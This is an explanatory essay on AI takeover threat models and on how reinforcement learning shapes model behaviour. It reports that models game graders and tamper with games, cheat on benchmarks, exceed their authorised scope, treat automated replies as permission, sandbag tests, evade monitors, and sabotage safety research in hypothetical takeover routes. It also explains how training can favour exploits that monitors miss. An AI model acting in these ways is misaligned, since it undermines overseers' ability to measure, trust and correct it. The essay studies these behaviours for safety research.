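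Even this comparison has a problem, because people can hardly study prime numbers full-time without farms to feed them, writing to record their results and schools to train their successors. A species with all of these already controls much of its surroundings, so progress towards the proof would also be progress towards taking over. An AI system, however, can use the civilisation that people have already built instead of building its own.

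"Taking over the world" is also vague. By number or total weight, insects or plants might have a better claim to having done it than humans. One can imagine a species that could defeat every rival but could never understand advanced mathematics. Such a species would show that the two abilities can be completely separate, while one that could prove the hypothesis but hasn't yet would not.

Humans show that a species can be good at gaining power before it is good at mathematics. Ngo hopes for the opposite order in AI, with systems becoming good at science before they become good at gaining power. The human example makes it more plausible that these abilities can develop separately, but an argument that science will come first has to be based on how people build and train AI.

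### Whether the line is arbitrary

Yudkowsky draws a line somewhere on the scale of difficulty, with safe systems below it and dangerous ones above. One objection is that nobody has explained why the line should be where he needs it. Systems might become dangerous once they can do tasks half as hard as those at his line, or only once they can do tasks ten times as hard.

Defenders of the argument admit that they don't know exactly how hard a task must be before only a dangerous system could do it. A vague threshold can still be real. Nobody knows exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, yet some men plainly are. But the threshold's position matters a great deal here, because if it is well above curing cancer, people can have the cure safely, and if it is well below, they should already be worried about systems that do much more ordinary work.

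Whether a task requires a dangerous system also depends on the resources the system already has. A system can work on a problem directly or first gain more money, computers or influence. If working directly is easy, it has little reason to gain these first. A developer could therefore make seeking them less attractive by giving the system everything it needs for the task. A more capable system would also find it easier to work directly, though it would be better at gaining power too.

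So the relevant measure is how hard the task is for a particular system with particular resources. A list of tasks ranked by difficulty can't show at what point the detour would become worthwhile for that system.

### Founding a billion-dollar company

Founding a billion-dollar company is one proposed example of a task that definitely requires a dangerous system. The person who proposed it immediately saw that the task is too loosely defined, because a program as narrow as a chess engine might make the money by trading shares.

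He therefore added that the company must sell a real product in an established industry with many competitors. He thought that only a dangerous system could do this, because a system that can outwit competitors is close to realising that it could outwit humans in general.

Someone else pointed out that the easiest way to meet the milestone might be to build a modest software company and then cause hyperinflation until it was worth a billion in a nearly worthless currency. Like Racter's book, this would satisfy the milestone's wording without showing the intended skill. It would also do enormous damage, so a milestone that excludes narrow methods could still be met by harmful ones.

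The example is less convincing when it moves from beating rivals to overpowering humanity. Many people have founded billion-dollar companies, and none of them could have taken over the world. A founder relies on banks, courts and employees, and most of them would stop helping her if she tried to overthrow the government. Her rivals also don't all unite against her, whereas people might unite against an AI system that tried to seize power.

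A *dangerous* system can mean one that can think of betraying people, or one that would succeed if it tried. The person who proposed the company test meant the first and accepted that such a system might still fail. That standard is low, since language models already tried to deceive their opponents in Payne's simulated nuclear crises. The second standard is much higher, and running a successful company is only modest evidence that a system meets it.

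In early 2026, AI agents were still some way from passing the company test. The best agent in Andon Labs' simulated vending machine business finished with far less money than a good strategy could have earned, and even a perfect score would not show that an agent could win customers from real competitors.

### Whether AI research comes first

In his older writing, Yudkowsky singled out one task, improving AI itself. He thought a system might reach a point where its improvements to its own design led to further improvements.

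Suppose each improvement leads to an average of *k* further ones. If *k* is 0.8, a single improvement leads to five in total, counting the first. If *k* is 0.9, the total is ten. At 1 or above, the total has no limit. A small gain in ability that pushed *k* past 1 could therefore turn slow progress into explosive growth. On this view, AI research would be the task to monitor, and a system could go from harmless to overwhelmingly powerful before it was very useful for anything else.

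In 2022 Paul Christiano argued that AI research is one of many things people do, so AI should become superhuman at it at roughly the same time as at other tasks, though he expected the times to vary widely. He guessed, without claiming precision, that AI would already be superhuman at 15–60% of tasks when it became superhuman at AI research. He also expected people to keep doing the parts of the research that AI did badly, so progress would speed up over years rather than suddenly.

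Christiano turned this into a testable prediction. When AI doubles the pace of AI research, he expects similar systems to be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, and probably about $1 trillion. If AI reached that point while producing little value elsewhere, that would be strong evidence for the older view.

Defenders of MIRI's position replied that it doesn't depend on AI improving itself. They pointed out that human abilities grew enormously after humans passed some threshold that chimpanzees never reached, even though people didn't redesign their own brains. They expect AI to cross similar thresholds, perhaps several at once. The comparison is suggestive, but it is a single case, and nobody knows what the threshold was or whether AI training has one like it.

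Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also argued in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that AI companies may automate their own research well before most other work, because they understand it best, pay very high salaries for it, and expect it to speed up everything else.

How a company divides its computing power could widen the gap. Greenblatt roughly guessed that OpenAI used a quarter of its computing power to serve customers, half for experiments and a quarter for large training runs. Once AI could do the research, a company might use a fifth to run its AI workers, three fifths for experiments and a fifth for training, leaving almost nothing for customers. AI might even stop doing some jobs it had started to take over, because the chips had become too valuable, though Greenblatt didn't expect this.

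Greenblatt and Christiano disagree less than they seem to. Christiano is guessing what AI will be able to do, while Greenblatt is partly guessing what companies will choose to use it for. So accountants could keep their jobs after AI researchers lose theirs even if accounting isn't harder for AI.

### Takeover without superhuman ability

Greenblatt thinks some routes to AI takeover might need only systems that are about as clever as people but work faster and coordinate very well. Other routes he describes, such as inventing overwhelming military technology, fit the common assumption that AI could take over only after surpassing humans at nearly everything.

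In one of these routes, rival countries build huge robot armies to keep up with each other, and the AI systems that control the robots turn on their owners. In the route he finds most plausible, the systems do nothing aggressive for a long time. They do useful work and distort the results of safety research, while people put them in charge of more and more of the economy and the armed forces.

Humans rarely manage anything like an AI takeover, partly because most don't want to and partly because plotters have to trust one another. If each of 100 plotters independently has a 2% chance of informing the police, the plot stays secret only 13% of the time. AI systems that shared a goal might not have this problem, so a takeover could be easier for them than for equally clever people.

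These routes also show that the difficulty of taking over can change. A system that controls no robots today might control a million in five years because people handed them over. It could then be able to seize power, which it couldn't do before, without having become any more capable. Better safeguards would make taking over harder. Greenblatt thinks the risk could rise or fall over time, depending on whether safeguards improve faster than AI does.

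How dangerous a system is depends partly on what it controls, so Yudkowsky can't judge the danger from its scientific achievements alone. Ngo also can't rely on a system being relatively bad at seizing power if people have made seizing power easy.

### How long the gaps would be

A dispute over *The Problem* was mainly about how much time would separate these abilities. MIRI argues that AI has tended to spend little or no time at the level of top professionals before far surpassing them. In go, for example, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

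Critics, including Greenblatt, objected that this exaggerates how fast progress usually is. A defender of the article accepted that go programs took about eight years to go from competent play to far surpassing every human, and that chess programs took about 40. Both descriptions of go can be true, because one starts with a program near professional strength and the other starts much earlier. AI performance in broad skills such as writing and programming has also stayed within the human range for longer than it did in go.

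Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, guessed that about 18 months would separate AI that roughly matches people at broad skills, such as software engineering and AI research, from AI so superhuman that preventing a takeover becomes much harder. He thinks this interval matters because people could study the earlier systems and use them for safety research.

Shlegeris also distinguishes the level of capability at which systems begin to plot against people from the level at which they could win. If plotting starts well before systems could win, people can catch weak systems plotting and test ways to stop it. If it starts well after, people will already have had help from very capable systems that weren't plotting. The worst case is that the two levels are about the same, and he sees no strong argument that they will be.

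Yudkowsky answered that even a slow approach eventually has to move from a safe system to a dangerous one. He compared this to raising a dragon. However gradually it grows, its owners learn to handle it while it is too small to burn down the city, then have to hope that the same methods work when it is big enough. He imagined two dozen things changing between the safe and dangerous stages, including six that nobody had foreseen. He thought people would die if a third of the safeguards then failed.

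One reply was that safeguards can back each other up. Suppose there are six, and each has a two-thirds chance of working, independently of the others. The chance of safety is about 9% if all six have to work, but 99.9% if any one is enough. With real safeguards, the chance would be somewhere in between, because a system clever enough to get past one might get past several in the same way. Neither calculation depends on how long the change takes, but a slower change would give people more time to find out which safeguards fail together.

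### Evidence since 2025

Greenblatt's forecast for software tasks has held up well. At the time of his interview, AI agents could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with a 50% success rate, and he expected them to manage tasks of 8 to 16 hours in a little less than two years. By May 2026 the best models seem to have managed tasks of close to 16 hours, the longest that METR's tests could measure reliably.

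Christiano gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to largely automate AI research within four years and a 50% chance within eight. It is too early to judge this forecast. METR's failed attempt to have AI models design useful tests suggests that research judgement was developing more slowly than programming skill. This fits Christiano's view that AI will gain different abilities over time better than the view that research ability will come first.

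Results on the ARC-AGI-3 games fit MIRI's description of rapid progress, since GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol even in the Standard harness. AI has stayed closer to the human range for longer in broader work, and the best agents on CWE-bench still failed about a third of the repairs.

Irregular's hacking tests give Ngo's reply some support, because Astra was much better at the technical work of exploiting flaws than at evading defenders. But hacking would itself be useful in a takeover. OpenAI's models also went from High to Critical in that field in about seven months, and a gap in one necessary skill might close just as quickly.

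None of these results tests the central claim that the first system able to do the hardest science could also seize power. If such a system finished a project as large as the Manhattan Project and didn't seize power, people still wouldn't know whether it had been unable to or had never tried.

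## How training shapes what a system can do and what it attempts

Training affects both whether an AI system could seize power and whether it would try. A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then improve it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. In programming and mathematics, the grader is often an ordinary program that runs the model's code or compares its answer with the correct one.

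Reinforcement learning can't directly strengthen behaviour that the model never tries, because that behaviour never earns a reward. But it strengthens any behaviour the grader accepts, including tricks the developers didn't intend. Scoring well by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task as intended is called *reward hacking*.

### How an exploit spreads

Suppose a model has two ways of approaching a set of programming tasks. It works honestly in 95% of attempts and succeeds 30% of the time when it does. In the other 5% it uses an exploit, a trick that fools the grader 60% of the time. After each round of training, the share of attempts that use each approach changes in proportion to its success rate. If the exploit's share is *x*, its share in the next round is:

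0.6*x*/(0.6*x* + 0.3(1 − *x*))

The exploit is twice as successful, so its odds double every round.

| Rounds of training | Attempts using the exploit | Attempts that score | Attempts that succeed honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 32% | 29% |
| 1 | 10% | 33% | 27% |
| 3 | 30% | 39% | 21% |
| 5 | 63% | 49% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 59% | 0.5% |

An evaluator who saw only the scores would think that the model was getting better at programming. Training would not reinforce an exploit that the model never tried, however well it would have worked. An exploit that it tried once in a million attempts would become more common than honest work after about 20 rounds, but only if it came up during training. A thousand attempts would have a 0.1% chance of including it.

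Task difficulty also matters, because training is most likely to teach a model to cheat on tasks that are too hard for it. If honest work succeeded 90% of the time, the same exploit would shrink from 5% of attempts to 0.7% in five rounds. If honest work never succeeded, the exploit would make up all attempts after one round.

Real training changes a model more gradually than training in the example does. A real model's behaviours also share one network, so rewarding one can make similar ones more frequent, including some the model has never tried. The rule that untried behaviour stays at zero therefore holds exactly only in the example.

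### Why abilities grow out of human order

A model learns fastest on tasks that it can attempt many times and that can be graded quickly. If it completes a task once in 1,000 attempts, 100 attempts have only about a 10% chance of producing a success to learn from, while 10,000 will almost certainly produce several. A developer can run 10,000 attempts at repairing a program, but not 10,000 year-long biology experiments. Training may therefore make one task much easier for AI than another that people find equally hard.

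Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in programming and mathematics, according to Newsroom America. It is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. This fits METR's finding that models were still poor at designing useful evaluations.

Training also affects the tests. Developers can train on any task that a program can grade, so testers who want such tasks to fairly measure real-world ability have to make them more realistic than the training tasks. In his list for METR, Kwa calls this hard.

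Many researchers attribute the uneven abilities of current models to how they were trained. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, thinks AI agents are best at software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Agents also did better on MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks, than on METR's main task set. METR suggested that this might be because MirrorCode's instructions are precise and checkable, or because companies were already training on similar tasks.

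One analysis tested this explanation on METR's data and found almost no support for it. The analyst had GPT-5.4 rate each task on about 25 features, such as whether an agent could check its own score with little effort and whether the task resembled the models' likely training. He then compared four leading models' success rate on each task with the rate predicted from how long the task takes humans. If the predicted rate was 50% and the models achieved 70%, the task was easier for AI than expected.

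The analyst had named three features in advance as the most promising. All three had small effects, and one of those effects was in the opposite direction from what he expected. Among the other features, only one had a significant effect: whether an agent could solve the task by combining known approaches. That effect was barely significant, and only on one of his measures.

He still believes the profile is jagged. METR's tasks are nearly all software tasks that a program can grade, so they differ little in the features that are supposed to matter, which could hide how much those features affect performance. METR also gives an attempt no credit if the model cheats, which can make a task look hard even when the model could have solved it. The ratings came from another AI model, and he checked only some of them.

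His best guess, based partly on records of the agents' work, is that they do well on tasks that are close to their training or that let them keep improving a solution in small steps. He suspects both patterns reflect a weakness at coming up with new approaches. The null result shows that people can't yet predict much about which software tasks will be easy for AI. It is weaker evidence about larger differences, such as the 40- to 100-fold gap between horizons for programming and for using a screen, which METR attributes partly to poor perception.

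Harmful tasks differ in how easily developers can train models to do them. Models can practice hacking during training but can't practice staging a coup, so ordinary training methods would probably make AI good at hacking first, even if people found the two equally hard.

### Playing a game and tampering with it

A chess engine can't cheat, because its program lets it choose only among legal moves. A language model with access to a computer has many more options. In early 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told language models to win against a much stronger chess engine. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 sometimes tampered with the game without any suggestion that they should. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

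Both models that tampered without prompting had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, but they also differed from the other two in many other ways. A fairer test compares the same model before and after this training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) makes this comparison for four pairs of models in eight settings, three of which involve coding.

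In one setting, a model has to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The grader checks little more than whether every task has an answer in the right format. A model cheats if it invents an answer without mentioning the empty file. In another, a model working in sales can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Cheating in either setting takes little skill, so the results mainly reflect whether a model is willing to cheat.

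All four models cheated more often after reinforcement learning, by between 32% and 170%. Cheating rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings, to about four times its earlier rate, but by only 43% in the others. Most of the training tasks had involved coding or mathematics, so cheating increased most in the kind of work the models had been trained on.

Part of the increase in cheating after training came from greater ability, since the original models sometimes couldn't get far enough to cheat in harder settings such as the one with the empty file. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues don't know whether the trained models were repeating tricks that had worked in training or had learned to cheat from rewards for honest work. Telling models not to use the exploit, or letting them give up, made cheating much less common but didn't stop it.

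### Cheating rates in different tests

Several organisations now measure how often leading models cheat. The Decoder reports results from AISI, which looked for forbidden shortcuts in its hacking tests. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety built a benchmark called CheatBench, which IT Brew describes in *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. The security company Gray Swan measures reward hacking in 25 scenarios, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

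| Test | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking tests (five models) | Claude Mythos Preview, 7.8% | GPT-5.4, 14.1% |
| CheatBench | Claude Opus 5.5, 11% | Grok, 78% |
| Gray Swan's scenarios | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |

Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench and 4.1% in Gray Swan's scenarios. But Claude models cheated much less than Grok or Gemini models on both tests. Since these are all highly capable systems, the differences between them probably come mostly from how their developers trained them.

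### One model with three time horizons

Cheating can make it almost impossible to measure a model's capability. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model tested with the same harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. The model's 50% time horizon depended on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

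| How METR scores cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not reported |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on six and fails two. Its success rate is 20% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 80% if cheating counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards those six tasks. For Sol, discarding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

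None of these figures directly measures how well Sol can program. The lowest counts every task on which Sol cheated as a failure, though Sol might have solved some of them honestly. The highest includes credit for work Sol didn't do. But finding a fault in a test is also a skill, and an evaluator interested in hacking might learn more from the cheating than from the honest attempts.

METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It relied instead on Sol's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research.

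METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol cheated so openly. OpenAI had noticed and reported cases in which the model misbehaved and tried to hide it, which suggests OpenAI would also notice more worrying tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

METR warns that if misbehaviour falls sharply in later models, they might have learned to avoid detection. IT Brew quotes a similar concern from Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers behind CheatBench. Suppose two exploits each fool the grader 60% of the time, but a monitor catches 90% of the uses of the first and 10% of the uses of the second. If the model gets no reward when caught, the first exploit is rewarded 6% of the time and the second 54%. The odds of the model using the second rather than the first then grow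 ninefold with each round of training.

GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% could therefore mean that OpenAI has largely solved the problem, or that the remaining cheating is harder to detect. There is no public evidence that the model is hiding anything, but the rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Attacks that nobody requested

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, so they were looking for another way to get a passing score.

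AISI later used simulations to test how often OpenAI's models would carry out attacks that nobody had asked for. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally completed one when AISI made the limits explicit in the instructions.

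Astra often asked for permission before acting and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had recognised that the reply was probably automatic. The other two models never asked. Asking before acting makes a model easier to supervise only if a person is available to refuse the request.

AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks, so the rates don't show what ordinary users of Astra would see. The model may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs that the environment was simulated. AISI still thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

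UK AISI reports that Astra exceeds its authorised scope more often than earlier OpenAI models. But OpenAI says that Astra is, in general, better aligned than Sol and better at staying within that scope. Both may be right about their own tests, because a model could respect its limits more reliably in ordinary work and still exceed them more often in a long hacking exercise.

Astra is also much better at hacking than Sol, so some of the difference between their rates may reflect ability. In Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, Astra succeeded 59% of the time and Sol 27%. If AISI's simulated attacks were equally hard, which is only a guess, Astra would have attempted them in about half of its runs (0.292/0.59) and Sol in about a quarter (0.063/0.27). Ability and propensity would then each explain a factor of about two in the difference.

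Agents have also gone too far in settings other than simulations designed to tempt them. In a separate security incident, UK AISI reviewed 122 test runs and found that agents had acted beyond the scope of the test in 10 of them. Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43.

### Why propensity needs its own measurement

Evaluators test what a system can do by looking for its best performance, but to learn what it will do they need to see its usual behaviour, and rare behaviour is easy to miss. If a model attempts an attack in one of every 10,000 runs, a test of 100 runs has a 1% chance of revealing it. A million runs by ordinary users would include about 100 attempts.

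The model must also behave in the test as it would elsewhere. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) therefore simulate a model working as a research assistant at an AI company, and measure whether it sabotages safety research and whether it can tell a test from real work.

Propensities also need a different kind of scale, because more ability never hurts, but a person can be too cautious or too reckless. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payouts are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A very cautious system takes the $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500.

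Their model gives each task an ideal band of propensity, with a lower and an upper limit:

*P*(success) = *A* × *L*(*s*(propensity − lower limit)) × *L*(*s*(upper limit − propensity))

Here *L*(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)), the same curve as in item response theory. The slope *s* sets how sharply success falls outside the band, and *A* scales the result so that success is certain in the middle. With no upper limit, the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter model of ability. For the choice above, they put the limits for risk aversion at −3 and 1. With a basic slope of 1, which their method adjusts to 1.65 for a band of this width, the formula gives these results:

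| Risk aversion | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|
| −5 (reckless) | 4% |
| −3 | 54% |
| −1 | 100% |
| 1 | 54% |
| 3 (very cautious) | 4% |

A system at −5 and one at 3 would get the same score for opposite reasons, and an evaluator using an ordinary ability scale would wrongly conclude that both were bad at arithmetic.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the method on six families of language models. They measured colour preference, attitude to risk, extraversion and readiness to answer without knowing, and pushed the models towards one extreme or the other of these traits. Propensities measured on one set of questions predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensity and ability together predicted success better than either alone. None of the four traits directly concerns harm, so it is not yet known whether the method would work for cheating or seeking power.

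Safety also seems to need more than one scale. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of up to 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. The three were how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context.

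Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones that looked harmful, so a higher score on one benchmark often went with a lower score on another. A developer that reported only an average could hide a serious weakness. The benchmarks also test only how models answer questions, not what an agent does on its own during a long task, which is when the unrequested attacks happened.

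Item response theory can also help detect *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately changes its performance in response to being tested. A model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones has an unlikely pattern of answers, even if its total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to act with extra caution on some test questions. Their check caught at least 80% of these cases and wrongly flagged 10% of normal models.

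If one model in 100 were sandbagging, only about 7% of the flagged models would be sandbagging, so a flag is a reason to investigate rather than proof. A model that changed its behaviour evenly across the whole test would be harder to detect this way, and evaluators would need to compare its results with its earlier ones.

### Habits, goals and power

Some AI safety researchers expect very capable systems to seek power no matter how people train them. Like Yudkowsky, they reason that a good enough planner would pursue money and influence because they help with almost any goal.

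Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, helped prove a mathematical version of this claim in 2021. For example, suppose switching a system off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on lets it choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the system's favourite, 90% of possible goals give it a reason to avoid being switched off. But training doesn't pick goals at random, and the proof is about perfect planners. Turner has since warned against treating it as a prediction about trained systems.

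In 2022 he argued that people also misunderstand what reward does. Reward strengthens whatever led to it, but the system need not come to want reward. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting may learn to sit when told without planning how to get more biscuits. Similarly, a model could learn to write good code without aiming for a high score. If it never tried to take control of the grader during training, training would not have reinforced such attempts.

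This shows that reward doesn't have to become a goal, but it still might. Suppose one model has learned a single trick that works on a tenth of its tasks, while another works out what each grader will accept and finds tricks for half of its tasks. Training would favour the second approach once a model had tried it, and that approach is close to treating the score as a goal. METR did find that Sol reasoned a good deal about how its test worked.

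The evidence so far does not fully fit either view. Reinforcement learning made models cheat more both in coding and outside it, which suggests that they had learned something more general than a few tricks. But the increase was much larger in coding, as Turner's account would predict if cheating is a habit tied to the training tasks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went to great lengths to get a passing score in an unfamiliar situation, as if the score were their goal. Yet some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is odd for a system that pursues only its own reward.

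The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether particular reinforcement learning caused the behaviour. Until developers publish that kind of evidence, outsiders can only guess how much of the behaviour was a habit learned in training.

Turner's view is not necessarily reassuring, because a model could develop a habit of seeking power without wanting power. Suppose a model succeeds at 30% of its tasks when it stays within its permissions and 60% when it takes extra access. By the same arithmetic as for the exploit, if it began by taking extra access in 5% of attempts, it would do so in 63% after five rounds.

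The two views differ most about situations that never came up in training. If Turner is right, developers can greatly reduce the danger by controlling what a model tries and what its graders accept. His critics expect a capable planner to work out for itself that power is useful, even if it never had a chance to seize any during training. A model that has learned to get around obstacles in thousands of software tasks might treat a person who wants to switch it off as one more obstacle. That depends on how far such habits carry over to new situations, which current tests measure poorly.

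In its report on Sol, METR judged that limited ability was still a more important barrier than good behaviour to a catastrophic loss of control. It expects behaviour to matter more as models become more capable.
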